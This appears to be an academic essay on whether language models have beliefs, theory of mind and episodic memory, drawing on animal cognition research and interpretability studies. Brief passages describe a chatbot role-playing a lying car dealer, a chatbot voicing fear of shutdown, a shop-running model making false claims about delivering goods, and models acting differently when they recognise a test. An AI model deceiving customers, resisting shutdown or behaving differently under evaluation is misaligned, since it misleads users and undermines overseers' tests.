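These philosophers mean different things by "deep" and similar words. For Shevlin, a concept is deep if it restricts how a system must work. For Schwitzgebel, a fact is deep if it lies beneath both behaviour and experience, so a feeling of revulsion is superficial. For Curry, deep beliefs are inner causes. *Deflating Deflationism* contrasts lean mental states with rich ones, and consciousness is among the richest. So although Schwitzgebel calls his theory superficial, it may be harder for a machine to qualify as a full believer under it than under the others, because the machine would have to be conscious.

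The classification of Fodor's theory of belief also varies between papers. Grzankowski, Shevlin and colleagues count it as undemanding, but Shevlin treats it as deep in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. The earlier, joint paper uses a short definition from 1987, which requires only inner states with content and the right effects. *Three frameworks* adds Fodor's requirement that thoughts have parts that can recombine, so that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Researchers are still investigating whether language models meet that requirement.

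### One agent under seven theories

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply a range of theories of belief to language agents, which are language models with added software that stores their observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans to suit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something if its memory file contains a sentence stating it.

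| Theory | What a belief is | Do language agents have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A pattern of dispositions to act and to enter other mental states | Yes |
| Interpretationism | What we attribute to someone in making rational sense of their behaviour | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | A pattern of dispositions that includes conscious experiences | Borderline, unless they are conscious |
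| Representationalism (Fodor in 1987) | An inner state with content and the right effects | Yes |
| Putnam's functionalism | A state defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states | Possibly |
| David Lewis's functionalism | Whatever state plays the role that everyday psychology gives to belief | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that scientists discover for belief in humans | Perhaps not |

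Psychofunctionalism is the least favourable to machines because it defines belief by the details of human psychology. According to Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and hold those beliefs more strongly over time if nothing disturbs them. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

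The agent is the same in every row, so the verdicts differ because the theories differ. Observing more of the party planning would not settle which theory to prefer. It would also be a mistake to count the rows and declare a majority for belief, since several of the theories are closely related.

We can't learn from a language agent's stored sentences alone whether it uses them as people use their beliefs. The verdict under representationalism seems to give the strongest support for a deep explanation, because it refers to inner states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of language agents that "their language of thought is English", and by this standard the chatbot's stored note about an allergy is a belief that the user has an allergy. But the note has no effect until the language model processes it together with everything else in its context window, and how the agent uses it depends on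 what happens in the model at that point.

### Chatbots as characters

A chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off seems to report a deep psychological state. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend treating such a statement as a character's line. The internet is full of dialogue in which people fear death, so a model continuing a human-sounding dialogue will often produce a character who fears it too. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) compares this to the logic of fiction. "Sherlock Holmes lives in London" is true if we take it to mean "in the stories", and on the role-play view "the chatbot is afraid" needs a similar qualification.

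Shanahan and colleagues think the closest comparison is with improvised theatre, because the model does not choose a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It can give answers consistent with its earlier ones and name an object that fits them at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. A person who had been thinking of a teapot would say "teapot" both times. The deep explanation that the chatbot had an object in mind all along falsely predicts that it would also name the same object each time.

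The example suits older chatbots better than current ones. Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could write down its choice in a hidden monologue, and many models now produce this kind of reasoning before they answer.

The role-play view also helps explain why a chatbot says something false. A chatbot that is making things up will give quite different answers when we regenerate its reply several times. One whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say each time that France are the champions, much as an honest person with old information would. One that is playing a dishonest car dealer may also keep giving the same customer the same answer. But its lies have to change with what the customer knows, so we can catch it by posing as one customer who knows the car's age and another who knows its mileage. These predictions are useful, and none of them requires the chatbot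 to have intentions of its own.

Shevlin asks why treating a chatbot as a character works so well. We can predict characters in a play because a writer or actor with a real mind decides what they do. For example, an improvising actor's character sounds distressed because the actor intends it to. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is any such actor behind a chatbot, writing that "it is role-play all the way down".

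One answer is that the minds behind the performance are those of the people who wrote the training text. Shevlin draws a comparison with exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result usually makes sense, although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits models that have had only pretraining, which drift between voices and personalities. It fits today's assistants less well, because they keep a stable personality, take in new information, use other software and cooperate with one another. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about pretrained models, and said it was unclear how much further training would affect their role-play metaphor. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires.

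Shevlin concludes that it is hard to explain an assistant's consistency without attributing some real beliefs and desires to it. Something in the system must keep the assistant's behaviour consistent, but it need not be the beliefs of the character the system plays. An actor who plays a frightened man, for example, intends to seem frightened, and that intention is a very different state from fear.

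The character's beliefs can also be useless for prediction. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a small shop in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who predicted a delivery from this would have been wrong, because Claude has no body.

### A machine that looks up every reply

If belief is only a pattern of behaviour, anything that produces the pattern should count as a believer. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that makes this hard to accept. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In Block's example, a large and clever team lists every conversation in which one party replies sensibly and with the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random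 and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence from the user, using the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

Block imagines a machine that takes its replies from a stored list. It would converse as well as a person for an hour, and a longer list would cover a longer conversation. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are excellent, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

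Block's example concerned intelligence, in the sense of being able to think at all, but it also works for belief. If the programmers did their job well, the machine will say that Paris is the capital of France whenever this is relevant, and stick to it. It therefore meets Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. A strict superficialist can accept this result. Schwitzgebel notes that on purely behavioural theories even an object made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it could always act like a believer. But most people would probably conclude from the machine's case that the theory is missing something.

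*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers behaviourists a different reply, namely that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This position is hard to defend if the machine answers as well as a person would in every possible conversation.

A better solution is to make the concept of belief slightly less shallow. We could say that a system has beliefs if it behaves like a believer and does not simply look up its replies. Block's argument rules out looking up replies but leaves many other kinds of process open. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds are engineered differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Shevlin could accept this change, since he calls belief only relatively shallow.

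Language models pass this modest test because they are too small to store a reply for every possible conversation. If a user chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, Block's programmers would need replies to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, sequences of remarks to cover every conversation of ten turns. A language model with a trillion parameters stores everything it has learned in 10¹² numbers. It may repeat some passages from memory, but it must produce most of its replies by a method that needs less storage, and this calculation does not show what that method is.

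### Fodor's argument from successful prediction

Fodor thought that successful prediction is good evidence of inner states. We constantly predict what other people will do from their beliefs and desires, as when we expect a friend who has agreed to meet us at six to turn up at about six. Fodor saw no reason to think the success of these predictions was "obtained by cheating", and he concluded that beliefs and desires are real states inside people that cause what they do. Shevlin observes that the same reasoning might apply to language models, since we can often predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as an assistant that knows a lot and wants to help.

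The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a weaker conclusion from the same success. He agreed that descriptions in terms of belief pick out real patterns in behaviour, but thought that very different inner arrangements could produce the same patterns. Block's machine supports this view, because we could predict its replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes, even though it contains only a list.

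We also have a specific reason to suspect what Fodor called cheating in language models. They are trained on human text, so we would expect human-like output whatever goes on inside them. This makes Fodor's argument weaker for a language model than for a person or a dog. It still has some force, because our predictions also succeed in situations that the training text did not cover, and something in the model must account for that.

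The care robot shows why it matters which internal process produces the behavior. Suppose that one robot keeps a single record of where the pills are, while another records where it finds them each time and goes to the most frequent place. Today both go to the old drawer, and we say that both believe the pills are there. Then a nurse moves the pills to a cupboard and shows both robots. The next morning, the first robot goes to the cupboard, and the second goes back to the drawer.

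A superficialist can say that the robots had different dispositions all along, so they never had quite the same belief. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide today which robot to rely on. We can discover dispositions that a system has not yet shown only by putting it in a new situation or learning how it works.

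## Theory of mind and whether the same test result shows the same ability

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others. A nurse uses it if she moves the pills to a new drawer while the care robot is out of the room and then expects the robot to go to the old one. She is predicting its behaviour from a belief she knows is false. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, and AI researchers now give language models versions of the tests psychologists use.

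The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. In a common version, a child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move will give the correct answer, the basket. Children who assume that Sally knows whatever they know will say the box. Children usually start to pass at about age four.

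### Chimpanzees and behavioural rules

David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She usually chose the solution, which they took as a sign that she understood what the man wanted. But she could have chosen a photograph of a man with a stick because sticks and distant food went together in her own experience. Several philosophers replied that a test involving a false belief would be better, because the subject would have to predict an action that does not fit the facts as she knows them.

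Chimpanzees did badly on such tests for decades. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe a 1999 nonverbal false-belief test that five-year-old children passed easily and chimpanzees failed. Chimpanzees did better when they competed for food. Low-ranking chimpanzees left food alone if a dominant rival could see it or had seen someone hide it.

Sceptics explained this success by a behavioural rule. A chimpanzee may have learned that rivals go for food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes, without understanding that rivals see or know things. This objection is hard to answer because even an animal that does understand other minds can observe only behaviour, so some behavioural rule would nearly always produce the same result.

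The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998. In the version that Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later developed, an ape tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of the rim. The ape can see through only one pair. Two people then put on the goggles, and the ape chooses which person to beg for food. It has never watched anyone act while wearing them, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about how their wearers behave and can use only its own experience of looking through them.

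Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried two variations on this idea at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a face mask was either opaque or see-through, and then watched an experimenter hold it to her face and turn towards a toy. They looked in the same direction as her in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. In a similar study with blindfolds, infants of 18 months had taken into account whether the blindfold was opaque or see-through.

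In the second experiment, the chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food. She sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching in. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a fly-screen lid, which the chimpanzees could see through while it stood open but which looked opaque to them once closed. The experimenter could always see through it. The 18 chimpanzees reached into the truly opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, and had no such preference when she left the room. They did not improve with practice, so they probably did not learn the right choice from losing food.

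Over 24 trials, 56 per cent is between one and two more correct choices than guessing would give. But the chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent, so the low score may reflect the difficulty of the whole game rather than particular trouble imagining the view through the screen.

### False beliefs in apes

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) reported the first positive results from a false-belief test with apes. The researchers used a method from research on infants, in which an eye-tracker records where the subject looks just before something happens. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched short films about a man and his enemy, an actor in a King Kong suit.

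In one film, Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes while the man watches. After the man leaves, Kong moves the stone to the other box, then takes it out and goes off with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes, and the film ends. An ape that considers only where the stone is has no reason to look at one box rather than the other, since the stone is in neither. In a second version, the man sees Kong move the stone to the other box and leaves before Kong removes it. An ape therefore can't succeed in both versions by always looking at the first hiding place, or always at the last.

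Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed the stone was. Guessing would produce a result this lopsided less than 2 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the man was looking for Kong himself in one of two haystacks, and 20 of 30 apes looked first at the one where he wrongly believed Kong was. Guessing would produce a result that lopsided about 10 per cent of the time, so this is weaker evidence. David Buttelmann and colleagues found in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) that apes also took a person's belief into account when they helped the person open a box.

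Heyes, in *Apes Submentalise*, accepted that the apes had anticipated the right action, but doubted that they did so by thinking about the man's mind. In the stone film he wore a bright green shirt. When the green reappeared, it might have reminded the apes where the stone had been when they last saw green. Heyes calls this submentalising, which means predicting behaviour through general processes of attention, learning and memory. She suggested repeating the experiment with coloured shapes in place of the actors.

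The team did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes followed the events but looked ahead much less often, and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct place. This is only weak evidence against Heyes's explanation, because a slight preference would be harder to detect with fewer looks, and apes may care less about what a green shape does next.

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had proposed instead that infants get similar results by using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues conceded that such a rule could in principle explain success on any test in which someone moves an object. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore combined the false-belief film with the goggles idea. They let 47 apes get to know a cloth screen, which was opaque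 for some and see-through at close range for the others. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind such a screen while Kong moves the object and takes it away.

Only the apes that had experienced the screen as opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object. Since both groups saw the same behaviour on film, a simple rule about behaviour cannot explain why they differed. But the evidence is thin, because only 30 apes looked at the boxes at all, 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The groups differed in total looking time but not in their first looks, the measure used in 2016. Kano and colleagues report that other researchers have had trouble repeating the original version of this test with human infants and adults.

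Even a solid result would leave two explanations open. The apes might have learned that the screen blocks a line of sight, and applied a more complicated rule about where someone last had a clear view. Or they might have what Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill call minimal mindreading, which tracks where someone last encountered an object without representing beliefs in general. Kano and colleagues recommend testing whether apes can understand someone who mistakes one object, seen from two sides, for two objects. Human adults can understand this, but a minimal mindreader could not. Shevlin and Halina wrote in 2019 that a consensus was emerging that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, although not everyone agreed.

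### ToMnet and GPT-3

In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict the next moves of simple programs by observing them search a grid for coloured squares. The programs could see only what was near them. In ToMnet's version of the Sally test, the squares changed places while out of a program's sight. ToMnet correctly predicted that the program would still head for its target's old position.

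Shevlin and Halina think psychologists would call this behaviour reading, because ToMnet learned only from examples of behaviour. They value the result for that reason. Psychologists had long suspected that behaviour reading was enough to pass a false-belief test, but they couldn't show it in an animal, because nobody knows everything an animal has learned.

ToMnet shows that success on the test does not require innate knowledge of minds, but it may do more than read behaviour. Children also learn about minds partly by watching what people do, and a network that has to predict programs with limited sight might well develop an internal record of what each one has seen. We can't tell from the training alone whether ToMnet did, just as nobody could tell that the Othello network had an internal board until researchers looked for one.

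Language models can take the test in words. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote new stories so that the model could not have read them before. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves the book to a basket. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader supplies the next word. In a matching story, Sean watches Anna move the book. They also varied which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last, and mentioned each place equally often. They made 192 versions from 12 basic stories.

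GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, gave the correct place a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5 per cent of the stories. People scored 82.7 per cent, but that figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they could not say where the object had really been. When these inattentive readers are included, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. The smallest models in the study did no better than chance.

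GPT-3 also favoured the book's old location when the last sentence contained "thinks", and its real location when Sean simply went to get the book. Writers often say that somebody "thinks" something when it isn't true, and GPT-3 had apparently learned this pattern. This helps it answer false-belief stories correctly but leads to errors when Sean has seen the book being moved.

Small changes to familiar stories could also mislead models of that period. Tomer Ullman (2023) used a story in which a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, a version of GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. Current models are far stronger, so a failure from 2023 is weak evidence about what they can do. A correct answer to the transparent-bag story wouldn't show much now either, because Ullman's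 paper has been online for years and its examples are probably in the training data.

### How much a pass tells us

How much we learn from a pass depends on whether a subject without the ability would have passed too. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(pass | has the ability) / P(pass | lacks the ability)

Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". When a subject passes the test, we multiply the odds that it has the ability by this ratio. A pass is strong evidence if the ratio is 10, but if the ratio is 1, even an impressive pass leaves the odds unchanged.

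Suppose a system with theory of mind would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a system without it would pass a new version 10 per cent of the time. A pass is then 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely from a system with the ability as from one without it. Now suppose the test is famous, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the training text included the story or close copies of it, with answers. A system that had seen them would pass 95 per cent of the time even without theory of mind. The chance that a system without the ability passes rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, so a pass is only about 1.2 times as likely from a system with the ability.

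| | New test | Famous test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the ability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing without it | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Probability of the ability after a pass, if it was 50% before | 90% | 55% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The model could get the same score in both columns, and that score could mean something quite different in each.

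The ratio also clarifies the dispute about apes. A subject that knows only the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" passes the ordinary false-belief test as often as one that understands beliefs. The ratio between those two explanations is 1, so testing a thousand more apes in the same way would not help decide between them. The goggles experiments were an attempt to find a test that a subject with only the rule would fail.

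Trott and colleagues use the name "duck test" for the view that we should credit machines with an ability on the same behavioural evidence that we accept for infants and apes. But the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. A language model has read many versions of the Sally and Anne story, along with textbooks explaining the answer, so it has a way of passing the test that an ape lacks. Ullman can therefore consistently hold that language models may lack theory of mind even though the tests are valid for people.

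Trott and colleagues contrast the duck test with "axiomatic rejection", the view that language models cannot attribute beliefs because of what they are, for instance because they have no body or social life. On this view, if a model passes a test, the test must be flawed. Someone who holds this view assigns zero prior probability to a model having the ability, so no test result can raise that probability.

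Researchers can misjudge either half of the ratio. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their 2025 paper, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use the horse Clever Hans as their example of crediting an animal with too much. The questioner's unconscious cues gave a horse that could not add a very good chance of tapping out the right answers, but observers thought it had almost none.

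The opposite mistake is to underestimate a system by overestimating how likely it would be to pass if it had the ability. For example, tokenisation causes language models trouble with long sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Grouping the digits from right to left, as the commas do, can greatly improve the answers, so concluding from the wrong answers alone that the model could not add would show anthropocentric bias.

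Voudouris and colleagues advise AI researchers to test rival explanations against each other, as animal researchers do. They warn that the right explanation may be one that nobody would consider for a human subject. For example, a model might fail a sum because of where the commas fall, which would not happen with a child. Another such complication is that recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, which may change how they behave.

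Passing varied tests is better evidence of theory of mind than passing the same test repeatedly. The philosopher Marta Halina argued in 2015 that if chimpanzees respond in the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, they are probably grouping these as situations in which someone cannot see. Trott and colleagues recommend the same strategy for language models. If a system without theory of mind has a 1 in 3 chance of passing each of three tests, and each test needs a different shortcut, it has a 1 in 27 chance of passing them all, but the chance is still 1 in 3 if a single shortcut works for all three.

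Trott and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this advice. People who do well on one test of theory of mind often do not do especially well on others, such as judging emotions from photographs of eyes. "Theory of mind" may be a label for several loosely related skills. If so, a model could have one and lack the rest, and an overall verdict on whether it has theory of mind would be meaningless.

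### Playing against an opponent

A game against an opponent who adapts has no fixed answer to remember, unlike a story test, whose answer the subject may have seen before. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two such games. Mentalisation means using beliefs about other minds to guide one's own choices.

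The first was the inspection game, which 67 people played. The player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking pays off when there is no inspection, and the employer tries to anticipate shirking. The players thought the employer was another person, but it was a program based on how people had played before. It tracked the player's choices and took into account what the player would expect it to do.

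Three of the models played under two conditions, with and without having to predict the employer's move before choosing.

| | Average payoff per round, choosing at once | Average payoff per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested |

GPT-5 already does some reasoning before it answers, so the researchers did not ask it for predictions. It did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when told to predict first. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds and hardly ever changed its choice, so testing it only this way would have badly underestimated its ability.

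Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet both models earned much more than before the instruction. The higher earnings therefore don't show that the instruction worked by making the models think about the employer. Earnings may have improved partly because the models no longer made the same choice every time, since players who switched more often tended to earn more.

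The researchers also asked which strategy best explained each player's sequence of choices. The simplest repeats choices that have been rewarded. A second tracks how often the employer inspects. The third, which they call influence play, also accounts for how the player's own choices affect what the employer expects. Influence play best explained the choices of the people, of GPT-5, and of GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they predicted first. It did not fit GPT-5 perfectly, since GPT-5 changed its choice in 53 per cent of rounds and simulated players using the strategy did so in about 43 per cent.

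In the second game, 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against three programmed opponents. The simplest opponent had no beliefs about the player, the next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated accounted for the possibility that the player was predicting its moves. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 outscored people against all three.

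The comparison was not quite fair to the people, who had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier rounds. The models had no time limit, and each prompt listed the last ten rounds. This written record may explain part of GPT-5's lead. A program that searched such a record for patterns might also beat these opponents without representing their beliefs.

These results rule out the explanation that models merely repeat answers from famous stories. They also fit the claim that GPT-5 reasons about its opponent's expectations. However, Sohail and colleagues could not examine the mechanism because the companies do not release the models' inner workings. They collected the data between August and October 2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since.

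### How one model keeps track of beliefs

Researchers can study the mechanism directly in models whose weights are public. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 70B using very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Carla didn't see Bob fill the bottle, the right answer is that she doesn't know what is in it.

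The researchers found that the model gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for its place in the order of the story, such as "first character" or "second object". When it reaches the word "beer", it stores the markers for Bob and the bottle with the marker for that drink. To answer a question about Bob and the bottle, the model uses their markers to find the matching drink marker, then uses that marker to retrieve the word "beer". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model forms another marker for this relation and uses it to add what Bob did to what it has stored about Carla.

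To check that these markers produced the answers, the researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one story into another. The answer changed as their account predicted. A test score could not have shown that the markers had this effect. The result is good evidence that the model was not reciting a remembered answer or just reporting the facts of the story, since it separately tracked what each character could have learned.

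This account is at Marr's algorithmic level, which is the right place to look for support for a deep explanation. But as Shevlin and Halina pointed out, psychologists do not agree on how adult humans attribute beliefs, so we cannot check whether people do anything like a lookback. Matching one marker to another is also a general way of retrieving information, which Heyes might call submentalising, and a model could equally use it to answer questions about which key opens which door. Trott and colleagues note that if people turn out to rely on similar general processes, we will have to decide whether to call this belief attribution in both people and models or in neither.

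The evidence quite strongly supports a shallow description of current models. We can predict much of what they write and do by supposing that they take into account what other people know and expect, and this works for new stories and games as well as for well-known tests. Direct evidence also supports a limited deep claim about one older model, which represented who had seen what and used this to answer questions about belief. Stronger models may well do the same or something more elaborate, but we can't tell which from a higher score.

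The evidence does not show that any model attributes beliefs by the process people use, or that a model that can follow Sally's marble will also recognise embarrassment or sarcasm. The evidence for apes has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Researchers cannot copy a chimpanzee's memory of one film into its experience of another, and the experiments rely on a few dozen animals and some small differences in where they looked. But apes have brains much like ours and cannot have learned the answers from psychology textbooks, so there are fewer ways an ape could pass without understanding.

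## Memory and how alike two mechanisms must be

Researchers worked out how Llama 3 70B keeps track of beliefs in short stories, but they could not compare its method with the human one because psychologists disagree about how people do it. Memory is easier to compare because engineers know how a chatbot stores a conversation, and psychologists know quite a lot about how people remember, including how much they can hold in mind at once and which brain regions they need for it. We can therefore ask more directly how alike two mechanisms must be before one word explains what both do.

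### Four things called memory

People use the word "memory" for several different things:

- Stored data is any record that a system can read back later, such as a file on a disk.
- Working memory keeps a little information ready for immediate use, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it.
- Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Most people who know this can't recall learning it.
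- Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, such as one's first evening in Paris.

Brain damage can destroy episodic memory but spare much of semantic memory. Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction, studied a man known as K.C., who had injured his brain in a motorcycle accident. K.C. knew that his family owned a summer cottage and could find it on a map, but he could not recall anything that had happened to him there.

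Tulving thought that K.C. had lost autonoesis, the conscious reliving that Tulving considered essential to episodic memory. A study of jays let researchers investigate the other features of episodic memory without first settling whether the birds relive anything.

### The jays and their worms

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the experiment in 1998. Western scrub jays prefer wax worms, the larvae of a moth, to peanuts, but the worms rot and the peanuts keep. The jays hid one food in one part of a sand-filled tray and the other food in another part 120 hours later. They could search the tray 4 hours after that. In some trials the worms had been hidden for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124 hours, and in others it was the other way round. Before the search, the researchers removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not find it by smell.

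Jays that had learned that worms rot searched first for worms if they had hidden them 4 hours earlier, but first for peanuts if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier. A second group had always found fresh worms, because the researchers secretly replaced the old ones. These birds searched first for worms after both delays. So the first group did not switch to peanuts simply because jays go wherever they hid food most recently, or because they forget within five days where they put the worms.

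The first group of jays must have combined information about what they had hidden, where and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because their results did not show whether a jay relives hiding the food. A person can know what happened, where and when without reliving it, as most of us know when and where we were born.

Researchers have since looked for other features of episodic memory, such as keeping details that seemed unimportant at the time. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) reports that pigeons, dogs, rats and dolphins have all passed tests that unexpectedly required such a detail. It also describes recordings from the hippocampus of chickadees, which hide food as jays do. A distinctive pattern of activity appeared when a bird hid an item and again shortly before it retrieved that item, but not when it only visited the place. This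 suggests that the pattern records the particular event, although the interpretation is open to debate.

### Reasons for doubt

Some sceptics follow Tulving and argue that nobody can demonstrate episodic memory in animals without demonstrating the feeling of re-experiencing, which nobody can do. Boyle and Brown reply that researchers who consider this feeling essential disagree about what it is. Boyle has also argued that the feeling has several components, such as representing the layout of a scene and the order of events, and that we can test for each of them. An animal with all these components might still feel nothing, but we can't rule this out for other people either.

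Others accept that animals have something like episodic memory but think it is a different kind of memory, for instance because it does not link events into a story. This standard seems too strict, since we would count a person's snapshot-like memory of a car crash as episodic even if it had no story. Species also often have different versions of the same trait. Fish hearts have two chambers, amphibian hearts have three and bird hearts have four, and biologists call all of them hearts. We need a way to decide which differences make a variant of episodic memory and which make another kind of memory. Boyle and Brown call this the Problem of Interspecific Variation.

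The function of episodic memory is also disputed. Many psychologists think it evolved to help us imagine and plan the future, in which case animals that can't plan probably lack it. But it may be a by-product of something else. To find out why it evolved, we would need to know which ancestors had it, and that depends partly on knowing which animals have it now.

Finally, the jays' choices may have simpler explanations than episodic memory. In 2023, Johanni Brea and colleagues built computer models of jays that could account for these choices using learned associations and a mechanism that tracks the age of each memory. They concluded that we need not suppose that jays mentally travel back in time. Boyle and Brown answer that it is unclear which explanation is simpler, and that learned associations might be how a jay's episodic memory works rather than an alternative to it.

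Boyle has proposed a way to settle which differences matter. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, her co-written paper *How Do We Know if Animals Remember?* suggests defining episodic memory by its most basic selected effects, meaning the most immediate things it does that explain why evolution kept it. For example, a heart helps an animal run from predators by pumping blood, but an animal that never runs still has a heart, because pumping is the more basic effect. Similarly, a jay might have episodic memory without using it to plan.

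In an earlier paper, Boyle argued that episodic memory serves to store information about the past, so that an animal can learn from an event long afterwards. Someone who discovers that a friend is a liar, for example, can go back over old conversations and draw new conclusions from them. Whether a machine's memory can have this function depends on what counts as selection. Evolution did not select anything in a chatbot, but engineers keep designs that work and discard the others. If only evolution counts, machines lack episodic memory by definition, however they work.

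### Experience replay

Some AI systems learn from old events in a fairly literal sense. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games in 2015, used a method called experience replay:

1. After each move, the program records the situation, what it did, the reward it got and the situation that followed.
2. It adds this record to a store of the last million moves and discards the oldest one.
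3. Every few moves, it draws 32 records from the store at random.
4. For each record it calculates a prediction error, much as in temporal difference learning, and adjusts its network to make the error smaller.

Suppose a simple program walks from room A to room B and then to a room with a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program corrects its predictions by half of each error. The first step produces no error, and the second produces an error of 1, which raises the value of B to 0.5. If the program later replays the step from A to B, the error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of A rises to about 0.23. The program has learned something new about room A without moving again.

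Rats may do something similar. When a rat rests or pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that respond to particular places often fire in rapid sequences that match routes it has taken. But the rat's cells fire in the order of a route, whereas DQN draws single moves at random. DQN also uses its records only to adjust the network, not to choose moves, so it would play just as well if we deleted all one million of them after training. But a person who lost every memory of past events would, like K.C., be seriously impaired.

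Other programs do use their records to decide. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues described a program that stored the best result it had obtained from each action in each situation. It then chose the action with the best result, and in a new situation it used the results from the most similar old ones. It could repeat a success after a single lucky game, while DQN needed many. But a table of best results is not a record of events, since it leaves out when each success happened and what else was going on.

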